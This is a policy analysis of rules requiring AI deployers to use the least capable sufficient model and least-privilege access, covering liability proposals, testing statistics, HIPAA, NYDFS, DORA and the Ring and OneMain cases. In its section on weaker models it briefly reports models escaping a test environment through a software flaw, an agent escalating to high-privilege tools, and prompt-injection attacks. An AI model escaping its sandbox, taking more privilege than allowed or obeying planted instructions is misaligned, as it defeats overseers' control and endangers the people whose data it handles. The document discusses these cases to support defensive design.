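*Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal for preventing catastrophe, argues that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy are highly risky, and that no one should build them until someone can guarantee they are secure. Aguirre counts a system as intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, general if it works on a wide range of tasks, and autonomous if it can carry out long or consequential tasks without much human oversight.

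He would impose strict liability for harm from systems that are high in all three, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, which means that a victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible parties and leave them to divide the bill. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system has one of these features:

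- It is weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, meaning that its developer designed and trained it for a fixed and limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning that it can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- The computation used to train and run it falls below set limits.
- It is demonstrably safe, secure and controllable.

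For most of these, the developer would write a safety case, which is an argument supported by evidence. A government agency, or an auditor accredited by one, would approve it. For the limit on computation, credible estimates would be enough.

Aguirre's proposal would give developers a financial reason to prefer lesser systems without anyone having to decide what a task needs. But a developer that accepted the liability could still build a system with all three properties for a trivial task. The proposal is not law, and it is aimed mainly at developers, so it would affect a retailer mostly through the products available and their prices.

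It might also give little credit for limits that a deployer adds. Suppose the retailer's complaints agent runs on a leading general model but can only issue refunds of up to $50, each with a clerk's approval. The model isn't narrow, because its developer trained it for far more than complaints. It may not be passive either, since removing the clerk is a modest modification. The retailer's vendor would probably have to argue that the whole system is controllable, using the refund limit and the clerk's approval as evidence.

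### When cost, energy and safety disagree

These proposals could favour different models for the same job. AFNOR gives a formula for the environmental cost of running an AI system for a year:

ax + b + cy

Here a is the cost of one request, x is the number of requests, b is the total fixed cost (including training), c is the cost of one retraining and y is the number of retrainings.

Suppose the retailer can either use a large shared model or fine-tune a small one of its own. The large model uses 5 units of energy per complaint, including a share of its original training. The small model uses 1 unit per complaint, plus 40,000 units for the first training and 10,000 for each of two retrainings a year. For x complaints in the first year, the small model uses x + 60,000 units and the large one 5x, so they use the same amount of energy at 15,000 complaints. Below that number, the large model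 uses less.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a smaller model isn't always more frugal. AFNOR says that a general model has a larger footprint than the specialised models that could replace it, but it is comparing them with the development of a new general model, and the retailer would be using an existing one.

The financial break-even point could be very different, because it depends on prices, salaries and how busy the retailer's machines are. Either model might be safer, whatever the volume. The small one might be more likely to follow a planted instruction, while the large one might use its tools in ways nobody expected. A law requiring the least capable sufficient model would therefore need to state the purpose of the limit. Otherwise, a deployer could pick whichever purpose supported the model it already wanted.

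### No single scale of capability

Even with an agreed purpose, no single scale ranks models from weakest to strongest. Parameter count is a poor guide. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. A retailer that chose it over GPT-4o would have a smaller, less general model that was better at calling tools, which is what lets an agent act. Similarly, Xu found that two minimal grants of access can each allow something the other doesn't.

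Aguirre relies on training computation partly because it is easier to measure, though he acknowledges that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A model could also count as small by one measure and large by another. DeepSeek trained a family of small models on text generated by its much larger R1 model. The Nvidia researchers count these models as small because of their size, but Aguirre would add the computation that went into R1.

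Capability also depends on the harness, the software that feeds a model its input, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The Nvidia researchers point out that a small model can reason better when something checks its answers or it can call tools. A rule based only on the model would not account for the harness's effect on capability.

A deployer can therefore improve a weak model's performance by improving the system around it, but this may also increase the model's access. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by calling other software. If the retailer switches to a small model and compensates with web search and wider access to the customer database, it reduces the model's capability but gives an attacker more to exploit. Any comparison should test whole configurations,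 including their permissions.

### How much reliability is enough

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would take. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cuts the length of task the model suffices for by more than 90%.

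Whether Opus 4.5 is sufficient for an hour-long job therefore depends on what happens when it fails. A 50% success rate may be plenty for writing code if a programmer can see at once that the code doesn't work and ask for another attempt, but 80% is far too low for an agent that pays invoices. Deployers also can't tell from METR's figures how long a task the model could handle at 99%, which is closer to what many businesses would want.

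An average pass rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. A complaints agent that wrongly passes 5% of cases to a clerk is a nuisance, but one that wrongly refunds fraudsters in 2% of cases could be much more expensive despite its lower error rate. Before comparing models, the deployer should decide which errors it can tolerate and set separate limits for the serious ones.

### What 192 passes out of 200 can prove

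Suppose the retailer requires its agent to handle at least 95% of complaints correctly. It tests a small model on 200 representative complaints, and the model handles 192 of them correctly, or 96%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 92% to 98%, so the model may well fall short of the requirement.

If the pass rate stayed at 96%, the retailer would need enough tasks to shrink the margin of error to one percentage point. The usual approximation gives

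n ≈ 1.96² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475

or about 1,500 tasks. The slightly more careful method behind the range of 92% to 98% gives about 1,800. Even that assumes the model scores exactly 96% in the new test. A model whose true pass rate is 96% will score a little lower about half the time and so fail to prove itself. To have a four-in-five chance of success, the retailer would need about 3,500 tasks.

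A model well above the required standard needs less testing to prove sufficient. One that passes 99% of tasks needs to be tested on only about 115 to show that it exceeds 95%. This makes the rule harder to follow, because the least capable sufficient model will usually be the closest to the standard and so need the most testing. Deployers with limited budgets will tend to choose a stronger model because they can show that it works.

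AFNOR makes this tension worse by advising developers to save energy by comparing models on the smallest sample that still represents the data. It warns that results from a small sample may be imprecise when the data are varied. Its advice seems fine for discarding clearly inadequate models. For example, if the small model had passed only 160 of the 200 complaints, the retailer could have stopped testing it.

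When the result is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. With 192 passes, the retailer loses if it must show that the small model is insufficient before using a larger one, and a regulator loses if it must show that the small model was sufficient. A law that didn't assign the burden would be very hard to enforce, because many honest tests will give unclear results.

### Whether a weaker model is easier to fool

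An important objection to choosing weaker models is that stronger ones may resist prompt injection better or follow limits more reliably. Some results described earlier support this. In Shi and colleagues' 2025 tests without Progent, planted attacks succeeded far less often against Claude Sonnet 4 than against the older GPT-4o. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 test, the small model Qwen3-8B chose over-privileged tools far more often than the leading models.

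These comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability, because different companies trained GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and may have put different amounts of effort into resisting attacks. Yang and colleagues successfully trained models to prefer low-privilege tools, which also suggests that a developer could teach a small model to respect limits without making it more capable in general. Fine-tuning a small model costs little. It's unclear whether the same training would help against prompt injection.

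Some evidence also suggests that limits can be less reliable when models are more capable. A much weaker model probably couldn't have found the software flaw that helped OpenAI's models get out of their test environment in July 2026, although that test is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would try to escape. In Yang and colleagues' test, even GPT-5.2 sometimes moved to a high-privilege tool after other tools had failed.

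Tight permissions make the choice of model less important for prompt injection. On AgentDojo, attack success rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 33 percentage points without Progent and by half a point with it. This is one benchmark and neither model is small, so an 8-billion-parameter model might not do as well. But the result suggests that if a deployer has restricted an agent's tools, using a weaker model reduces safety less than the figures without Progent imply.

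The objection is therefore strongest for agents that read text from strangers and need permissions an attacker could misuse, such as an agent that answers customer email. It is weaker for a coding agent that works on trusted files in a sandbox but can run any command there. That agent rarely encounters planted instructions, and its deployer is relying on it not to find a way out of the sandbox.

A deployer can partly address this problem by including resistance to attacks in its definition of "sufficient". Suppose the retailer accepts a model only if fewer than 1% of planted instructions work. To be 95% confident of this, it would need to test about 300 planted instructions and see all of them fail, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones.

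### Duties that someone could check

Taken literally, a duty to use the least capable sufficient model would require a deployer to test every weaker model on the market and start again whenever a new one came out. A duty to run a documented comparison is more realistic. The retailer would write down the standard it requires and why, as AFNOR suggests, then test its preferred model alongside a weaker one and a solution without AI. It could then claim to have chosen the weakest of the tested options that met the standard, and an auditor could check this by rerunning the tests.

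The auditor should look at the individual results as well as the totals. Suppose the large model passes 197 of the 200 complaints and the small one passes 192. If they share two failures, they differ on only seven complaints, of which the large model passes six and the small model passes one. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. The comparison therefore gives the retailer only weak evidence that the large model is better.

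The auditor also has to check that the comparison was fair. A retailer that wanted the large model could give the small one a careless prompt, skip the fine-tuning and report that the small model had failed. Requiring the same effort for each candidate would help, though auditors would find effort harder to inspect than a score.

A law could instead presume that a narrow system is enough and require the deployer to show otherwise. AFNOR's definition of a frugal service is somewhat similar, because the provider has to demonstrate that it needs AI. Such a presumption would settle the unclear case of 192 passes in favour of the small model. This seems reasonable for sorting complaints, where a clerk can correct mistakes. It would be a bad rule for work where errors can injure people, since it would push deployers towards a model that may not be good enough.

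A deployer that has bought a general model and can't make it narrower can still switch off abilities the task doesn't need. The complaints agent doesn't need to run code, browse the web or remember one customer's conversation during the next. An auditor can verify these settings in minutes. Switching off these abilities limits the agent's action-space more than the model's capability. The model could still write a malicious program in its reply, for example, but the agent would have no tool to run it.

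Finally, a deployer can use a small model by default and call a large one only when the small one performs poorly. Both *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* and AFNOR recommend versions of this approach, which also produces evidence during ordinary use. If the retailer's small model passed 80 of 1,000 complaints to the large one, an auditor can use the logs to examine whether those 80 needed it. The auditor would also have to sample the other 920, because a small model may fail to detect when a task is beyond its ability.

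An attacker could write a confusing complaint so that it reaches the large model. That may not help the attacker if the large model is harder to fool, but it would if the retailer had also given that model more tools for difficult cases. The retailer should therefore restrict both models to the same order and the same $50 limit, and send the clerk anything that needs more access.

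## The minimum necessary rule in US health privacy law

A deployer can ignore most of the requirements described so far without breaking any law, but US hospitals must follow the minimum necessary rule. It requires them to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to what the purpose needs. The rule is part of the privacy regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which most health organisations have had to follow since April 2003. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has had more than two decades to enforce the rule, so it is a good test of how a binding duty of least privilege works in practice.

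### What the rule requires

The rule binds health plans, clearinghouses that process claims data, and providers that bill electronically. It also binds their "business associates", outside companies that handle patient information for them. Their general duty, set out in section 164.502(b) of the regulations (eCFR, *Security and Privacy*), is to make "reasonable efforts" to limit information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose.

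Section 164.514(d), in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, has more detailed duties:

- For use by its own staff, a hospital must identify which people or groups need patient information for their jobs, which categories they need, and any appropriate conditions. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access to match.
- For routine disclosures and requests, such as claims sent to insurers, it must have policies that limit the information. These can be standard protocols.
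- For other disclosures and requests, it must write criteria and review each case against them.
- Before using, disclosing or requesting a whole medical record, it must specifically justify why the purpose reasonably requires all of it.

According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital's policies must include the justification for using whole records. HHS has clarified that the hospital doesn't need a separate justification for each patient's record, so one paragraph in a policy could cover thousands of patients.

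The rule requires reasonable efforts to limit access, so a hospital that makes none breaks it, however well it documents its reasons. But a hospital doesn't have to find the smallest possible amount of information regardless of the burden.

### Why treatment is different

The rule has six exceptions. It doesn't apply to information that a patient receives about themselves or has authorised someone to use or disclose, to disclosures to HHS for enforcement, or to uses and disclosures that other laws or other HIPAA rules require. The most important exception covers disclosures to health care providers, and requests by them, for treatment. If a cardiologist at another hospital asks for a patient's record to treat them, the hospital can send all of it without considering which pages the cardiologist needs.

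The treatment exception doesn't cover use within the hospital, so the hospital still has to define what its own doctors can see. This may make little difference, because HHS says hospitals can adopt policies that give doctors and nurses involved in treatment the entire record as needed. The distinction probably exists because a hospital can plan its own staff's access in advance, whereas a dispute over what to send to another hospital could delay care. HHS also said it would watch for signs that the rule was hindering timely care.

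A hospital could therefore have a good case for giving the whole record to an agent that helps a doctor choose a drug. The case is much weaker for an agent that prepares bills, because billing isn't treatment. A hospital that used one agent for both jobs would need to restrict the agent's access whenever the agent switched to billing.

### An agent that prepares hospital bills

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for billing. After each visit, the agent reads the patient's record, picks the codes for the diagnosis and the care provided, and sends a claim to the insurer. It also answers insurers' questions about claims. The hospital runs the agent on its own systems, using a strong general-purpose model, and nobody approves the claims before they go out. To get the agent working quickly, the IT department gave it an account that can open and edit every part of every patient's record.

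The provisions on internal use refer to persons in the hospital's workforce, and an agent is not a person. That probably doesn't exempt it, because the general duty applies whenever the hospital uses patient information, no matter who or what reads it. The HIPAA Security Rule, a companion set of regulations on electronic records, requires the hospital to allow access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, and the hospital's policies for granting those rights must be consistent with the privacy regulations.

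The regulations don't list the information that billing needs, but applying them to the agent gives roughly these results:

| What the agent's account can do | Whether the rule allows it |
|---|---|
| Read the name, insurance details, visit date and billing codes | Yes, because a claim needs them |
| Read the doctor's notes from the visit | Yes, if the agent has to work out the codes from them |
| Read notes and test results from unrelated visits | No, unless the hospital can explain why billing needs them |
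| Read the whole record | Only with a specific justification, which ordinary billing would rarely provide |
| Open the records of patients who have no bill due | Unclear, though the agent has no billing reason to read them |
| Edit or delete clinical notes | The rule doesn't clearly address this |

Federal rules prescribe standard formats for electronic claims. The minimum necessary rule exempts anything that other HIPAA rules require, which probably includes the mandatory fields in these formats, so the hospital wouldn't have to justify including them.

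If the agent loads a patient's whole record into the model to find the code for one diagnosis, the hospital has used the whole record, even if the claim is only a few lines long. Ordinary software could instead extract the notes from the visit and pass only those to the model. The hospital might reply that the agent makes fewer mistakes when it sees the patient's history. It could test this as *PRISM* suggests, by running the agent on past visits with and without the older notes. If the error rate barely changed, the justification for using the whole record would be weak.

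### Which patients and which actions

The rule is less precise about which patients' records the agent can open. It requires the hospital to specify categories of information, and lets the hospital decide which conditions on access are "appropriate". HHS says the hospital doesn't have to review each use, and describes the duty as limiting access to staff who need it "based on their roles". A billing clerk may therefore be able to open any patient's billing information, and the hospital could argue that its agent should have the same access.

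The hospital could fairly easily limit an agent's access more tightly, because its software can identify the visit the agent is billing and open only that record. As such controls become cheaper, OCR could argue that "reasonable efforts" now include them. HHS's commentary, reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, gives this argument some support. It explains that the original proposal considered an organisation's ability to limit the information and expected it to spend a reasonable amount doing so. But HHS left its factors for judging what was reasonable out of the regulation's text, so a hospital could dispute them.

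The minimum necessary rule limits what the agent reads and sends, so an agent that only needs to read clinical notes might comply even if it can also delete them. The Security Rule partly fills this gap by defining access to include writing and modifying data, and by requiring policies that protect records from improper alteration. However, it requires reasonable and appropriate protection, which is different from removing every permission the task doesn't need.

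### Requests from insurers and work by vendors

Suppose an insurer asks for evidence that an operation was necessary. If such requests are routine, a protocol could limit the agent to sending the surgeon's report. An unusual request needs individual review, although the regulations don't specify that a person must do it.

The hospital may treat an insurer's request as the minimum necessary when that is reasonable, because the insurer is also bound by HIPAA. This makes the agent's job easier, but an attacker could pose as an insurer and ask for far more than a claim requires. Before disclosing anything, the hospital must verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't already know, so an agent that disclosed records to anyone who sent a convincing email would put the hospital in breach.

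An outside company that ran the agent, or hosted the model and received patient information, would generally be a business associate, so the minimum necessary rule would bind it directly. Its contract with the hospital couldn't allow it to use the information in ways that would be unlawful for the hospital, with limited exceptions, such as for the company's own administration. Any subcontractor that handled the information would have to accept the same restrictions. This is an advantage over the voluntary frameworks, under which a deployer has to negotiate such terms itself.

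The hospital could also avoid the rule for some work, such as testing the agent or fine-tuning a small model, by using de-identified records. To de-identify them, it must either remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers, or have an expert determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing identifiers is fairly simple in billing fields but harder in doctors' notes, where a name or date can appear anywhere in the text.

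### How violations come to light

The hospital would have to keep much of the evidence an investigator needs. The Security Rule requires it to give each user a unique identity, record activity in its systems and regularly review those records. It must keep the required documentation for six years. If the billing agent has its own login, the logs could show that it opened psychiatric notes while preparing a bill for a broken arm.

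However, OCR rarely looks at such logs before something goes wrong. It started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. It opened 730 compliance reviews that year, and 663 of them (91%) followed reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people.

An agent's excessive reading may never lead to such a report. Using patient information in a way the privacy regulations don't permit counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. If the billing agent read too many notes but they never left the hospital, the hospital could probably meet that test. If a planted instruction got the agent to email those notes to a stranger, the hospital would almost certainly have to notify the patients and HHS. Breach reporting therefore helps OCR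 find excessive access mainly after it has caused harm.

Complaints are the other main source of cases, but a patient is unlikely to know which files a billing agent opened. Using or disclosing more than the minimum necessary was the fifth most common issue in complaints between April 2003 and October 2024, according to HHS's *Enforcement Highlights*. In 2024 it wasn't among the top five, so it appeared in at most 122 complaints, the number for the fifth issue. HHS may have counted some complaints about excessive disclosure under the broader category of impermissible uses and disclosures, which had 660 that year.

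OCR received over 374,000 complaints between 2003 and October 2024, most of which didn't qualify for enforcement. It resolved over 31,000 cases by requiring changes or giving technical assistance after investigating. In another 152 cases, it reached a settlement or imposed a penalty, for about $144.9 million in total.

Penalties fall into four tiers based on how much the organisation was at fault. In 2019 HHS significantly lowered the annual maximum for three of them because it had decided that this was a better reading of the law. OCR asked Congress in 2021 to raise the maximums, and HHS reported that a lack of funding was limiting enforcement.

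### Security guards in the patient records

The best-known example of excessive access may be Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state, where 23 emergency department security guards used their logins to open patients' records without a job-related reason. The guards could see names, addresses, insurance information and some treatment notes (HHS, 2023). HHS counted 419 affected patients. The hospital agreed to pay $240,000 and accept two years of monitoring.

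The case fits the minimum necessary rule well, since security guards rarely need to read treatment notes. IAPP's *OCR issues $240K fine over records snooping* (2023) quoted OCR's director as saying that organisations must ensure staff "can only access the patient information needed to do their jobs". Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* said the alleged violations fell under both the privacy and security rules.

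HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* names only one potential violation, of the Security Rule's requirement to have reasonable policies and procedures. The hospital didn't admit liability. The case is therefore good evidence that OCR will act on excessive access, but weak evidence of how OCR would decide how much access a particular job needs.

The corrective plan required new policies limiting access to authorised "persons or software programs", so it would have covered an AI agent that the hospital introduced during the monitoring period. But the hospital signed the settlement in May 2023, more than five years after it reported the breach in February 2018, and a hospital could replace an AI billing agent several times in that period.

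Three cases from 2024, all described in HHS's report to Congress, also involved access that was too broad or poorly controlled:

| Organisation | Sum | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants | $1,190,000 | A former contractor got into the records system three times, affecting about 34,310 people | Security Rule |
| Providence Medical Institute | $240,000 | Ransomware attacks affected 85,000 people's data, and the organisation lacked policies to keep out unauthorised people and software | Security Rule |
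| Holy Redeemer Hospital | $35,581 | The hospital sent a patient's full record to a prospective employer when she had asked it to send one test result | Privacy regulations |

The Gulf Coast case is the closest parallel to an agent that keeps permissions after its task ends. Among other failures, the practice had no procedures for ending former workers' access or changing current workers' access. A hospital that retired its billing agent but left the agent's account active would make a similar mistake.

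In the Holy Redeemer case, the hospital sent far more information than anyone needed, and OCR found that it had no permission for the broader disclosure. OCR therefore didn't need to apply the minimum necessary rule, which limits how much an organisation can share for a purpose the law allows.

### Why the Security Rule does most of the work

HHS's summaries of the 22 settlements and penalties from 2024 do not mention the minimum necessary rule. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity*, a law firm's analysis of 20 cases from that year, found that 15 involved the Security Rule. The most common alleged violation, in 13 of the 20, was an inadequate risk analysis, the assessment of threats to electronic patient data that the Security Rule requires.

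One likely reason is that these violations are easier to prove. An investigator can ask for the risk analysis and see that it doesn't exist. To show that a billing agent has too much access, the investigator has to argue about what billing requires, and the hospital knows more about that.

HHS has given hospitals wide discretion in that argument. It tells each organisation to develop policies that reflect its own business practices and workforce. In 2009 Congress ordered HHS to issue guidance on what "minimum necessary" means, but the explanation described above predates that order. HHS issued it in December 2002 and revised it in April 2003. It also carries a disclaimer that HHS guidance generally doesn't have the force of law.

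In January 2025, HHS published a proposal to strengthen the Security Rule, including new standards for risk analysis, multi-factor authentication and incident response plans. The proposal hadn't taken effect by 9 July 2026, when the eCFR showed that HHS had last amended the rule's access provisions in 2013. The proposed measures could make it harder for an attacker to take over the billing agent's account, but they wouldn't help the hospital determine which notes the agent needs.

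### Autonomy and the choice of model

Even a strictly enforced minimum necessary rule would not limit the billing agent's autonomy or capability. The hospital doesn't have to show that billing needs an agent, that a weaker model would fail, or that claims can safely go out without a clerk's approval. If the agent sees only the necessary fields, it can send a thousand wrong claims without breaking this rule, although it might break others.

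The Security Rule could affect these choices indirectly. The hospital must assess the risks to its electronic patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. An honest assessment would consider that an insurer's message might contain planted instructions and that the agent can send data without approval. The hospital could choose to narrow the agent's access, use a model that is harder to fool or require a clerk to approve unusual disclosures, as long as the remaining risk was reasonable. OCR would only have to prove that the hospital had failed to assess or control the risks, not that the agent had more autonomy than billing requires.

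## Access limits in financial and consumer protection law

Financial firms also have legal duties to limit access. New York has a detailed rule for the banks, insurers and lenders it licenses, a federal rule covers other US financial firms, and the EU sets technical standards for its financial sector. These rules mostly describe access in terms of staff and their jobs, so it isn't always clear whether they cover an AI agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also used a general law on unfair business practices to act against excessive access.

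### New York's rule on access privileges

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) adopted its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, in 2017. It applies to anyone who needs a licence or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. NYDFS regulates more than 3,000 firms, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024).

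The original regulation told firms to limit users' access to systems containing "nonpublic information", such as customers' account numbers, but didn't say how far. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) set the limit at what is necessary to perform the user's job. Under section 500.7, a firm must now also:

- keep privileged accounts, which can do things like add other accounts or change system settings, to a limited number and to the functions the user's job requires
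- use those accounts only for work that needs them
- review all user access at least once a year and remove whatever is no longer necessary
- promptly end people's access when they leave.

This duty to choose the lesser option is, on its face, stricter than the health privacy rule, which requires only "reasonable efforts". But the firm bases its limits on its own risk assessment, which gives it some room to argue for broader access.

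A New York lender might use an AI agent to answer borrowers' questions and change their payment dates, through an account that can open every loan file. The regulation defines an "authorized user" as an employee, contractor, agent or other person, and a "person" as an individual or entity. "Agent" here means someone who acts for the firm, so on a narrow reading the limit on user access doesn't directly cover software.

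Privileged accounts are different because their definition includes service accounts, which software uses to log in. If the lender's agent could create accounts or change system settings, the lender would have to limit those powers to what the user's job requires, although it's unclear whose job that is when the user is a program. The regulation therefore covers an agent with administrator powers more clearly than one that only reads customers' files, though read-only agents are probably more common.

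In practice the gap may be small. If a clerk may open only a few loan files but can ask the agent for any file, the lender has arguably given the clerk too much access. The lender also has to update its risk assessment whenever new technology materially changes its cyber risk, and an agent that can open every loan file would seem to do that. NYDFS can ask to see the documents behind the lender's security programme, so it could check whether the lender considered the agent's access.

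NYDFS has written to firms about AI without changing these duties. Its October 2024 guidance covered the cybersecurity risks of AI and added no requirements, as Insurance Journal reported. In May 2026 it sent two more letters, prompted by frontier models that may find and exploit software flaws faster, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither letter imposes new legal requirements, though NYDFS signals in both that it expects firms to act (Willkie, *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*, 2026). The 2026 letters are mainly about attackers who use AI rather than lenders whose own agents have too much access, but tighter access would limit the damage in both cases.

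### The Safeguards Rule

New York's regulation became a model for the federal Safeguards Rule, according to NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024). The FTC issued the Safeguards Rule in 2002 and published a revised version, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), in December 2021. According to the FTC's *Safeguards Rule* page, the rule binds financial institutions under the FTC's jurisdiction and requires them to ensure that their service providers also protect customer information.

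The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 314.4* (2022) requires a firm to let only authorised users access customer information, and to limit them to the information they need for their "duties and functions". Customers may access only their own information.

"Duties and functions" fits software better than "job" does, and it would be hard for a lender to argue that the provision doesn't cover its agent. If the agent counts as an authorised user, the lender must limit it to the information it needs; otherwise, the lender may not let it access customer information at all. The lender could argue that the agent only acts on behalf of an authorised employee, but then the agent should have access to no more than that employee needs.

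Limiting which customers' files the agent can access matters when borrowers talk to it directly. If the agent can search every loan file, a borrower who tricks it may see someone else's debts. Running each tool under the user's identity, as OWASP advises, would prevent this.

Like the minimum necessary rule, the access provision limits which information people can reach more than what they can do with it. If the agent had the power to change payment dates but didn't need it, the lender would have to consider that power in its risk assessment, which must cover the misuse, alteration and destruction of customer information.

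### The EU standard under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets technical standards under it. Its Article 21 requires each firm to write and implement a policy that assigns access according to "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege principles". The firm must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and withdraw access without undue delay when someone no longer needs it.

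This standard covers AI agents more clearly than the two American rules do. Article 20 requires firms to identify the people and "systems" that access their information, and an AI agent that opens loan files is surely such a system. The purpose is to let firms assign user access rights under Article 21.

The requirement for a unique user account, however, mentions only staff, so a lender might run three agents through one account. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 21, which requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and always be able to identify who did what. If one of the agents opened a file it shouldn't have, the lender would struggle to show which one.

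Article 21 also applies to technology in general, not only customer data, so permission to change a payment system counts as access. It requires firms to separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that could get around a control. Under this rule, an agent that can both add a payee and approve a payment to that payee could be a problem even if it uses each permission every day. The rule is close to Noyan's proposal to ban dangerous combinations. New York's section on access has no equivalent rule.

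Each firm's obligations depend on its size and risks, and some firms follow a simplified version of the standard. DORA also requires firms to review how they manage technology risks and report on that review to their regulator. The regulator can therefore ask about an agent's access before anything goes wrong, but unless it investigates, it may see little more than the firm's own account.

### Ring and the customers' videos

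Ring sells home security cameras, which many customers put in bedrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos until September 2017. Until July 2017, nothing stopped them from downloading the videos and sharing them.

The FTC argued that this access was excessive by comparing it with what people's jobs required. A customer service agent might need one customer's videos to solve a problem, but could watch those of thousands of customers who had never asked for help. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from inside bedrooms. The access so clearly exceeded what these jobs required that the FTC didn't have to work out exactly how much each one needed.

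The complaint also describes how one employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women over three months in 2017, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems didn't detect this. Broad access had made it harder to tell spying from ordinary work. When a colleague noticed and reported the employee, her supervisor at first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts.

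Ring then narrowed access in stages. From September 2017, customer service agents needed the customer's consent for access. From February 2018, engineers needed a business reason, and a year later most staff needed consent. Ring kept developing and supporting its cameras after these changes, which is good evidence that the earlier access was unnecessary. *PRISM* applies much the same test to agents' tools.

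The FTC didn't rely on a specific rule about access. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC brought three counts:

- Ring misled customers about the security of its cameras.
- It unfairly let thousands of employees and contractors watch private videos without customers' knowledge or consent.
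- It unfairly failed to provide reasonable security against unauthorised access.

The second count comes closest to enforcing least privilege, but it also depends on the lack of consent and the injury to customers. A company that gave staff access they didn't need to harmless data would be much harder to pursue on this basis.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023). The payment settled allegations both of excess access and of failing to stop hackers from getting into about 55,000 customers' accounts. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

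Ring also had to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed for research and, where feasible, any models developed from them. For 20 years it must limit each employee or contractor to the recordings their job requires, review that access every year and log each time they open one. Independent assessors check the programme after the first year and then every two years, and they may not rely mainly on what Ring's managers tell them. This is much closer supervision than any of the voluntary frameworks provides.

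But the FTC sued in May 2023, nearly six years after the spying began. It could in principle have acted before anyone was hurt, because the law also covers practices likely to cause injury. It would first have had to find out about the access, and even Ring didn't know how often people had misused it.

A rule about staff can easily fail to cover software. The order's access limits apply to employees and contractors, and another provision restricts "human review" of recordings, so neither would clearly apply if Ring let an AI agent search customers' videos. The order might still limit the agent indirectly, because Ring would have to assess and control the risks to those videos.

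### OneMain and the shared accounts

In May 2023 OneMain, a consumer lender with 2.45 million customer accounts, agreed to pay a $4.25 million penalty under a *Consent Order* with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). NYDFS had examined OneMain's cybersecurity for the period from the end of 2016 to March 2020, then opened an investigation. It found violations of five sections of its cybersecurity regulation, including the one on access, and didn't say how much of the penalty related to each.

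Most of the evidence on access came from OneMain's own internal audits in 2018 and 2019. The auditors found that:

- staff reviewed access by hand, on a network with hundreds of applications and more than 11,000 users
- administrators shared accounts, so it was hard to tell who had done what
- some accounts still had the default password that OneMain gave to new users
- a file of passwords sat on a shared drive in a folder called "PASSWORDS", which call centre staff could move or delete, although the file itself was encrypted.

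NYDFS concluded that OneMain had failed to maintain and review users' access. Unlike the FTC in its Ring case, it didn't examine people's jobs to show that particular employees could see too much. It didn't need to, because it applied the older wording of the rule, which had no limit based on the user's job. As in health privacy enforcement, poor management of access was easier to prove than excessive access.

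A regulator could use the same kind of evidence against a firm that manages its agents badly. An examiner can establish that several agents share an account, or that nobody has reviewed their permissions for two years, without deciding which loan files an agent needs.

NYDFS ordered OneMain to put in place, within 180 days, a plan for reviewing and maintaining access, and to report the results within another 60 days. The order doesn't specify what access any job should have.

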